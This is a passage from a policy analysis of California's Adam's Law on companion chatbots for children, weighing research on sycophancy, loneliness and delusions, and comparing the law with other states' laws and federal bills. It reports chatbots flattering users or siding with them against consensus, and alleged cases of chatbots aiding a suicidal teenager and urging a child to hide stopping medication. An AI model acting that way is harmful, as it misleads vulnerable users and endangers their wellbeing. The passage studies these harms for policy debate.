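The two sides read the recent California rulings very differently. Johnson (2026), who advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the Design Code, wrote in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court had "upheld" SB 976 and largely rejected NetChoice's attacks. "Upheld" is too strong, because the court only refused to block most of SB 976 at an early stage. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* concluded that the parts of the Design Code "that actually do things are dead", which is also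 too strong, because the court lifted the block on age estimation. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) is more balanced, describing a narrower injunction that still covers several of the Code's most consequential provisions.

The rulings suggest that a challenge to particular clauses of Adam's Law would be more likely to succeed than a challenge to the whole law. A trade association could bring such a challenge, or an operator could wait for a prosecutor or family to sue and then raise the First Amendment as a defense, separately from any defense under Section 230. Character Technologies did this in Garcia, so the first ruling on the output rules could come in a case about an injured child.

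## Whether the evidence supports the law

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that California heavily regulated the design of online services in 2026 before it had enough information to judge the lighter rules of earlier years (Shekhovtsova, 2026, *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety*).

The criticism covers both social media and companion chatbots. On social media, Shekhovtsova points to SB 976, the 2024 law that let parents decide whether their children could use personalized feeds. The complaint about timing is accurate for chatbots, where the earlier law is SB 243. Newsom signed Adam's Law just over eight months after SB 243 took effect and almost ten months before operators had to file their first reports.

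Waiting for those reports would not have settled much, however. They will give the number of crisis referrals but not users' ages, and they will not show whether a break reminder every three hours helped any child. To find that out, California would have needed a different kind of study, which SB 243 did not require.

The argument implies the state should keep the lighter rules, measure their effects and tighten them only if they fail. Reason Foundation's *Roundup of California’s 2026 technology bills* (2026) judges each bill by whether it fosters innovation, competition and consumer choice. Those are reasonable concerns, but a law could do badly on all three and still protect children. Adam's Law also leaves parents more choice than the criticism suggests. They can change the default settings, but not the rules on what a chatbot may say.

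### How many young people use chatbots for company

Estimates run from about one in eight to about one in two, largely because surveys measure different things. The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and was conducted online. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up. Pinterest, which endorsed Adam's Law, may have been involved in the study, because the full title of Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital* page names the company.

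Young Life, a Christian youth organization, got a similar result in 11 countries, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Two papers on sycophancy cite figures for specific uses of AI among teenagers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites 12% using it for personal support, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites 30% using it for serious conversations.

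| Source of the figure | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's attorney general | Teenagers | Using companion chatbots at all | About half |
| Minnesota's attorney general | Teenagers | Using them daily | 11% |
| Gallup | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Having used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Having an AI companion | More than a third |
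| Survey cited by Cheng and colleagues | Teenagers | Talking to AI instead of people for serious conversations | 30% |
| Survey cited by Ibrahim and colleagues | US teenagers | Turning to chatbots for personal support | 12% |

None of these numbers is a good estimate for Californian children. Gallup's sample includes adults and leaves out anyone under 15. Its respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were the least interested in AI, and 20% of them used it daily, so the 33% average may be too high for California.

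Common Sense Media called companion use "mainstream teen behavior" in its 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, Fox News reported. That is fair if it means many teenagers have tried a companion chatbot, but the Minnesota figure for daily use suggests far fewer rely on one.

As for why teenagers turn to AI companions, most of the Young Life respondents who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. A teenager in a study by the research group Hopelab, quoted in Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, mentioned loneliness and added that "real people are mean and judging and AI isn't".

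### Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-studied danger. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did (49% in the version that *Science* published in March 2026, which the Assembly privacy committee quoted to legislators). One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

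The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants read about an imaginary dispute and saw either a sycophantic AI reply or one that agreed with the human consensus. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imaginary dispute, at 62% and 28%.

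In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. An operator that tunes its chatbot to please users could therefore make it worse for them without noticing. But the researchers measured people's intentions just after the exchange, not whether anyone later apologized.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

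The drop seems to come from comparing people with the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to.

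Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement could mislead even a careful person. Suppose a user has a theory and asks a chatbot for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world, so if the theory were wrong, the user would eventually see an example that didn't fit. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples based on the user's theory, and the user grows more confident because they mistake these for independent evidence. In their mathematical model, such a conversation doesn't change, on average, the chance that the user holds the correct theory.

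In one experiment, 557 adults had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot giving confirming examples might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

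By contrast, the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an ordinary chatbot made people's choices more accurate where there was a correct answer, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic. It also brought their choices closer together, though less so when the chatbot was made more sycophantic. The results probably differ from those of the number puzzle because a chatbot that gives advice can contribute knowledge the user lacks, while the one in the puzzle only supplied examples. The paper does not rule out harm on subjects closer to a person's identity, which may include a teenager's quarrel with a parent.

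These experiments tested adults. Children might be more easily swayed, as supporters of the law assume, but the results do not show by how much.

These studies also fit the enacted law rather badly, because it covers excessive praise, not sycophancy in general. The chatbots that made people less willing to apologize did so by taking their side, which a chatbot can do without praising them. The number puzzle was the closest test of praise, because one chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct. About 11.8% of its users found the puzzle's rule, roughly twice the share for the ordinary chatbot. With around 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that praise was the main problem. The law's list of forbidden behavior therefore largely omits the kind of sycophancy with the best evidence of harm.

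### Loneliness and delusions

People in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonelier, or whether something else explains both.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely because they have just changed schools, and half of them try a companion chatbot. A quarter of the other 800 also try one. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, a survey would find that 33% of users are lonely (100 of 300), compared with only 14% of non-users (100 of 700).

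Studies that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. If each causes the other, a teenager could get caught in a loop. But this kind of study cannot rule out a third cause, such as a breakup that leads first to late-night chatting and then to months of isolation.

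The evidence on delusions comes mainly from clinics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about dozens of patients who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. One psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco had treated 15 such patients. The doctors did not say that chatbots cause psychosis, and there is no formal diagnosis for delusions linked to chatbot use.

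The committee also cited OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of the company's weekly users, roughly 0.07% at the time, may show signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency. Some of them would have become ill anyway, but it is impossible to tell how many without a comparison group of similar people who do not use chatbots. The figure also covers all ages, not just children. It is better evidence that operators will encounter many users with these emergencies, and so need to know how to respond, than that chatbots cause them.

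The committee quoted a mechanism proposed by researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, an "echo chamber of one" in which the chatbot and the user reinforce each other's statements. The number puzzle supports part of this, since people grew surer of wrong answers. But the puzzle took them about five minutes, and growing surer of a wrong answer is very different from having a psychotic episode.

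### What lawsuits and case reports can show

The committee's analysis lists eight cases in which someone has alleged that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. At least three concern people aged 18 or over.

Such cases can show a lot about how a product behaved. If the conversations quoted in the Raine complaint are accurate and complete, ChatGPT kept answering practical questions from a boy who had already told it when he planned to die. Whatever a jury decides about the cause of his death, an engineer can learn which safeguard failed from that record.

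These cases cannot show how often chatbots harm children. Lawyers and reporters find the cases that ended terribly, while conversations that persuaded a child to call a friend don't lead to lawsuits. A chat log also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had shown risk factors for years, his parents argue that ChatGPT made things worse, and they could both be right. A verdict would settle who is liable for his death without measuring the risk to other teenagers.

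The letter from 42 attorneys general has the same weakness. It includes a parent's report that a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the family. The letter calls such exchanges "widespread", but a sample of complaints cannot prove that.

Some of the law's rules can be justified without knowing how often chatbots harm children. There is no good reason for a chatbot to urge a 13-year-old to self-harm, so a few well-documented instances are enough to justify requiring operators to try to prevent it. Rules that restrict every child need better evidence, because most of the burden falls on children who were never in danger.

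### Evidence of benefit

Moen reports that in short experiments, people felt less lonely after chatting with an AI companion, with an improvement similar to that from talking with a human. The company behind that review sells its own app, but it also reported the less favorable 12-month result. The two findings are compatible because a conversation can make someone feel better that day without reducing their loneliness a year later.

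Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar. The sycophantic chatbot made people feel better after each session and feel more understood, but over three weeks they felt no more understood by the people around them.

Gallup's researchers found that online friendships mostly add to in-person ones, and about 93% of their respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. They could not tell whether AI companions also add to human relationships or replace them. The roughly 7% without a strong in-person friendship matter more for judging the law. Young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and relations with parents. Such a teenager might benefit most from a chatbot but also be the most easily harmed by one. If the parents are distant as well, there may be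 nobody to link an account and raise the time limit.

The argument that chatbots help with schoolwork rests mostly on how much teenagers use them for it. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users do so, which suggests the use is common but doesn't show that they learn more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* does report improved accuracy, which gives some reason to expect real benefits from a general assistant. The time limits would restrict those assistants too.

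### Time limits, reminders and memory

None of these studies tested any of the three measures by comparing children who had it with children who did not. Their evidence is indirect and not very encouraging.

**Time limits.** The experiments found effects after brief contact. The number puzzle took a median of 5.4 minutes, the conversation about a real conflict lasted eight rounds, and the three-week study involved one conversation every other day. A child could probably do all of this without reaching the one-hour limit. The limit makes more sense as protection against very long conversations, since chatbots in tests have handled suicide and self-harm worse as conversations went on. It might also free up time for sleep or friends, but six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so a teenager whose chatbot stops at nine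 o'clock may open TikTok instead.

**Reminders that the chatbot is an AI.** The people in these experiments knew they were dealing with AI, and it still affected them. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies to the imaginary dispute sounded human or machine-like, and sycophancy had its effect in both styles. Minnesota's attorney general, whom the committee quoted, was skeptical for a different reason, arguing that the products' design conveys a false "humanness" despite the reminders. A notice could still help a 9-year-old who does not know that the replies come from AI. The likely benefit is small for a 16-year-old who already knows, though the drawbacks are also small.

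**Memory switched off.** Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, but participants still felt slightly better understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. Turning memory off therefore does not prevent this kind of attachment from growing. The study had no group whose chatbot remembered them, so it cannot show how much faster the feeling would have grown with memory on. Three weeks of advice about careers and habits is also very different from a year of talking to the same romantic character. Keeping memory off by default may well reduce attachment, but so far that is a guess based on how relationships usually work.

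Better evidence would not be hard to get. Operators already have the accounts and usage records. They could assign willing families to different time limits or memory settings, and ask the teenagers about sleep, mood and friendships before and after. This would raise far fewer ethical problems than assigning children to a chatbot designed to flatter them.

### The comparison with social media

Supporters of the law answer that children cannot wait for such studies. The Common Sense Media report *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026) notes that Facebook was 17 years old when Frances Haugen, a former employee, revealed internal documents about harm to young users in 2021. The report says Congress has still not passed a law to protect children from addictive social media, and it urges governments to act on AI now.

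James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) that millions of children were using companion chatbots with "no safety standards, no accountability, and no recourse". That overstated the problem in California, where SB 243 had since January required a suicide protocol and let injured users sue.

The comparison holds only if social media did the damage, which is disputed. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Science is Not Settled*, Alajaji (2026) argued that independent researchers have repeatedly found the evidence "mixed, blurry, and often contradictory". The foundation campaigns against age restrictions and acknowledges that it does not do social science. Its argument is also about social media bans, not chatbots, and a chatbot that discusses suicide with a child poses a more direct danger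 than a feed of videos.

Supporters are right that if chatbots are harming children, a five-year study means five more years of harm. This argument is strongest for rules that take little away from anyone, such as turning off push notifications or trying to stop a chatbot from encouraging an eating disorder. It is weaker for a two-hour limit on a 17-year-old with an essay due, because acting early also has a downside there and the benefit is unproven. It also does not help in choosing between measures, since it supports a three-hour limit as much as a two-hour one.

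Haugen's story more strongly supports a different kind of rule, one that makes companies share their data, since outsiders learned what Facebook knew only because an insider took the documents. The June version of SB 1119 would have required the Attorney General to give qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data for studies of chatbots and child safety. That requirement seems to have been removed in August, along with the Attorney General's annual report.

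## Adam's Law as a model for other states and Congress

The idea that Adam's Law could become a national standard comes mainly from OpenAI and the press. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary predicted that it would set the standard for young people's safety with AI, and the headline of Forlini's Fortune article raised the same possibility. It is unclear whether the legislators who wrote the law have made that claim.

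Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, was more cautious, saying that other states could follow either California or New York once their legislatures reconvene in 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Other states could copy the law, companies could apply its rules to users everywhere, or Congress could adopt something similar. As of early December 2026, no known bill or official proposal had copied its text. This is weak evidence that other states are uninterested, because Newsom signed the law only in September and many legislatures do not meet in the fall.

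### Chatbot laws in other states

States were passing chatbot laws well before Adam's Law. In late August, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. Adam's Law and New York's S 9051 bring the total to at least 18. Some bills failed, including one that Arizona's governor vetoed, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

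The table compares Adam's Law with four others. Washington and Oregon enacted theirs in March 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 on May 29 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026), and New York's governor signed S 9051 on October 28. "None listed" means the Colorado summary or Gluck's comparison does not mention the requirement.

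| Law | What triggers the protections | Age assurance | Behavior toward children that it restricts | Outside audits | Lawsuits by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | The operator determines that the user is a child, or protects everyone | Required unless the operator protects everyone | 14 kinds, including romantic interest, excessive praise and discouraging breaks | Every two years; first by January 1, 2029 | Yes, for actual harm from some violations |
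| New York S 9051 | The operator has not established that the user is an adult | Required before offering the restricted features | 12 kinds of feature, including flattery, personal opinions and the use of personal matters from earlier sessions | None | None; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | The operator knows the user is a minor | Required; operators must estimate users' ages | Sexual content, simulated emotional dependence, and points or rewards for engagement | None listed | Unclear |
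| Washington HB 2225 | The operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | None listed | Sexual content and manipulative techniques, including excessive praise, simulated loneliness and encouraging secrecy | None listed | Yes, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Oregon SB 1546 | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | None listed | Sexual content, claims to be human or sentient, simulated dependence or romance, and variable rewards | None listed | Yes; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

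Suppose a user who has given no age mentions being in ninth grade. In Oregon, the operator probably has reason to believe the user is a minor. In Washington, the remark might not count as knowing the user is a minor, so the protections could depend on whether the chatbot is directed to minors, a phrase the law does not define. In California and New York, the operator should already have checked the user's age or applied the protections to everyone.

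The other four laws take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of Adam's Law. From then, operators in Washington will have to remind a 14-year-old every hour that a chatbot is an AI, but California will have no equivalent rule until July.

Adam's Law is the only one of the five that clearly requires outside audits. But South Carolina's 2026 law on the design of online services for children also requires annual independent audits, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors Privacy in 2026* (2026). Parental controls are already common in chatbot laws. Colorado, Connecticut and Georgia require them for all users under 18, while Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska require them for children under 13 and, in some circumstances, older children.

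Other states also have rules that California lacks. Washington's law covers chatbot replies designed to isolate a child from family or friends, which Adam's Law mostly leaves out. Oregon restricts variable rewards, which some of SB 1119's supporters wanted California to ban.

Colorado may also produce better public evidence than California. Operators must report to the state each year from July 2027, and the state must publish the reports. The attorney general can require "any additional metrics necessary" to judge whether safeguards work, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In California, only the operator, its auditor and sometimes the attorney general will see most audit findings.

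### What other states could copy

Adam's Law drops the part of California's rules that other states have matched most widely, the three-hour interval between reminders. New York's 2025 companion law required a notice at the same interval for all users, and nine of the state laws enacted in 2026 that Gluck and Fryc list also use it.

California may itself have borrowed from Washington's law, which restricts "excessive praise" designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use. That law also restricts statements that discourage breaks, and requests for gifts that the chatbot presents as necessary to maintain the relationship. Adam's Law covers all three in similar language, and legislators added its rule on praise in August, about five months after Washington enacted its version. Alternatively, both states could have drawn on an earlier text.

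Adam's Law depends on other California rules, so another legislature could not copy it unchanged. The age assurance section relies on California's device signal and its social media regulations. The version of the audit section that applies relies on AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors. Another state would need similar laws or would have to write the missing rules into its bill. For audits, it could start with the version of section 21814 that California is not using, which contains its own rules on auditors.

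Age assurance methods may be easier to share between states than the text suggests. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy California and Colorado, based on both states' draft rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) left operators some flexibility because the technology is changing quickly, according to the statement accompanying the draft. Colorado took comments until at least October 26, so the final rules may differ.

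### Whether companies will apply California's rules everywhere

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* pointed out that many operators will have to comply with the laws of California, Oregon and Washington at once. Gluck suggested that some operators might give every user Washington's hourly notice instead of working out who is a minor and keeping different timers. In that case, companies would adopt the strictest rule on each subject rather than one state's whole law.

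Some of Adam's Law could spread this way. A company usually offers the same underlying model across the country, so if a risk assessment for California shows that a new version encourages disordered eating, fixing it will probably protect children in Texas too. The time limits may not spread, because they are account settings that a company could switch on only for Californians. It has a commercial reason to do so, since the limits reduce use.

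New York is likely to have more influence than California on what chatbots say, because its list is stricter in several ways and takes effect first. An operator that trains one model to satisfy both states would have to follow New York's rules on opinions and emotional questions and add California's time limits and parental controls.

### The case for banning companion features

New York's S 9051 resembles AB 1064, the vetoed California bill that would have kept children from chatbots capable of certain harmful conduct. S 9051 lets children use a chatbot but prohibits the operator from giving them "unsafe AI companion features". It covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions for limited business uses, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). ChatGPT fits that definition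 whether or not it can meet a user's social needs.

New York's restrictions go well beyond California's. If a 14-year-old asks which of two songs is better, the chatbot may compare them but may not present a preference as its own opinion. The law also bars the chatbot from using personal matters from earlier sessions, so it may not ask on Tuesday about an argument with a friend that the child described on Monday. A parent in California could allow that question by turning memory on, but New York's law has no parental override.

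Operators cannot escape liability under Adam's Law by taking "reasonable measures". The law applies if a design feature generates a prohibited output "at any point" during an interaction. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

Some child advocates prefer this approach because it restricts the product directly. Under Adam's Law, which OpenAI helped shape, companies assess their own risks and choose what measures are reasonable. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, praised New York's legislators for refusing to "let Big Tech write the rules" (Tech Oversight Project (2026)).

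Common Sense Media supported both Adam's Law and New York's law, but its chief executive, James Steyer, called New York's the strongest AI safety bill for children in the country. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the group also described the New York bill as "a model for other states to follow". Because Common Sense Media helped write the ballot measure that Adam's Law builds on, its praise for New York's bill weakens the claim that California has set the standard.

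New York's law also fits the research on sycophancy better than California's does. It restricts "flattery or sycophancy", so it should cover a chatbot that always takes a teenager's side without praising them. California's rule does not cover that behavior.

The Business Council of New York State argued in a May memo that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The council represents businesses that could have to comply, but its concern resembles Newsom's reason for vetoing AB 1064. The concern has some merit because New York's law also lacks a reasonable-measures standard. Gluck also said that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where "ordinary conversational responsiveness" ends.

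New York's memory rule may make some children less safe. It covers information about a user's mental health and, unlike California's, has no exception for information needed to protect a child, so a chatbot might have to ignore what a suicidal child told it a few days earlier. An operator could point to New York's 2025 companion law, which is still in force and requires reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm, but the new law does not explain how the two laws interact.

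The federal GUARD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would go further still by prohibiting AI companions for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A ban would avoid arguments over flattery and memory, but it would also take away whatever comfort or practical help children get from these products.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had several proposals on chatbots and children in 2026 but had not agreed on one. By late June, the House had passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety rules. It would require a notice every three hours that a chatbot is not human, according to Gluck and Fryc. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure as an obstacle.

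A Senate committee then advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By late August, two Senate chatbot bills had cleared committee: Democratic Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and Republican Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed Cruz's bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

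Two newer bipartisan bills address many of the same issues as Adam's Law. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California introduced in June, would create a federal framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). Both bills came before Newsom signed Adam's Law, and their similarity to it does not show that either was copied from SB 1119.

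There was no sign by early December that any of these proposals had become law.

### Whether federal law could override Adam's Law

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. How much it overrides depends on what Congress writes. If Congress required a notice every three hours as a minimum, California could keep its one-hour session limit. If Congress also barred states from regulating how chatbots treat children, the limit could be preempted even though an operator could obey both rules.

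The sponsors of the House package revised it in June, partly to address Democrats' concerns about how it treated state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). It is unclear how much of Adam's Law would survive under the version the House passed.

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws conflicting with the administration's policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Adam's Law remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

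The order barred the advisers from recommending that Congress preempt state child safety protections, which should help Adam's Law. But that exception does not cover the task force's lawsuits, and Congress does not have to follow the advisers' recommendation.

Even a federal law with a similar exception could lead to disputes over what counts as child safety. The default time limits and the crisis response protocol would be easy to defend. Age assurance would be harder to defend because it also affects adults, and an operator could argue that requiring them to prove their age regulates AI services generally. If a court agreed, California might keep its protections for children but lose its main way of identifying which users are children.
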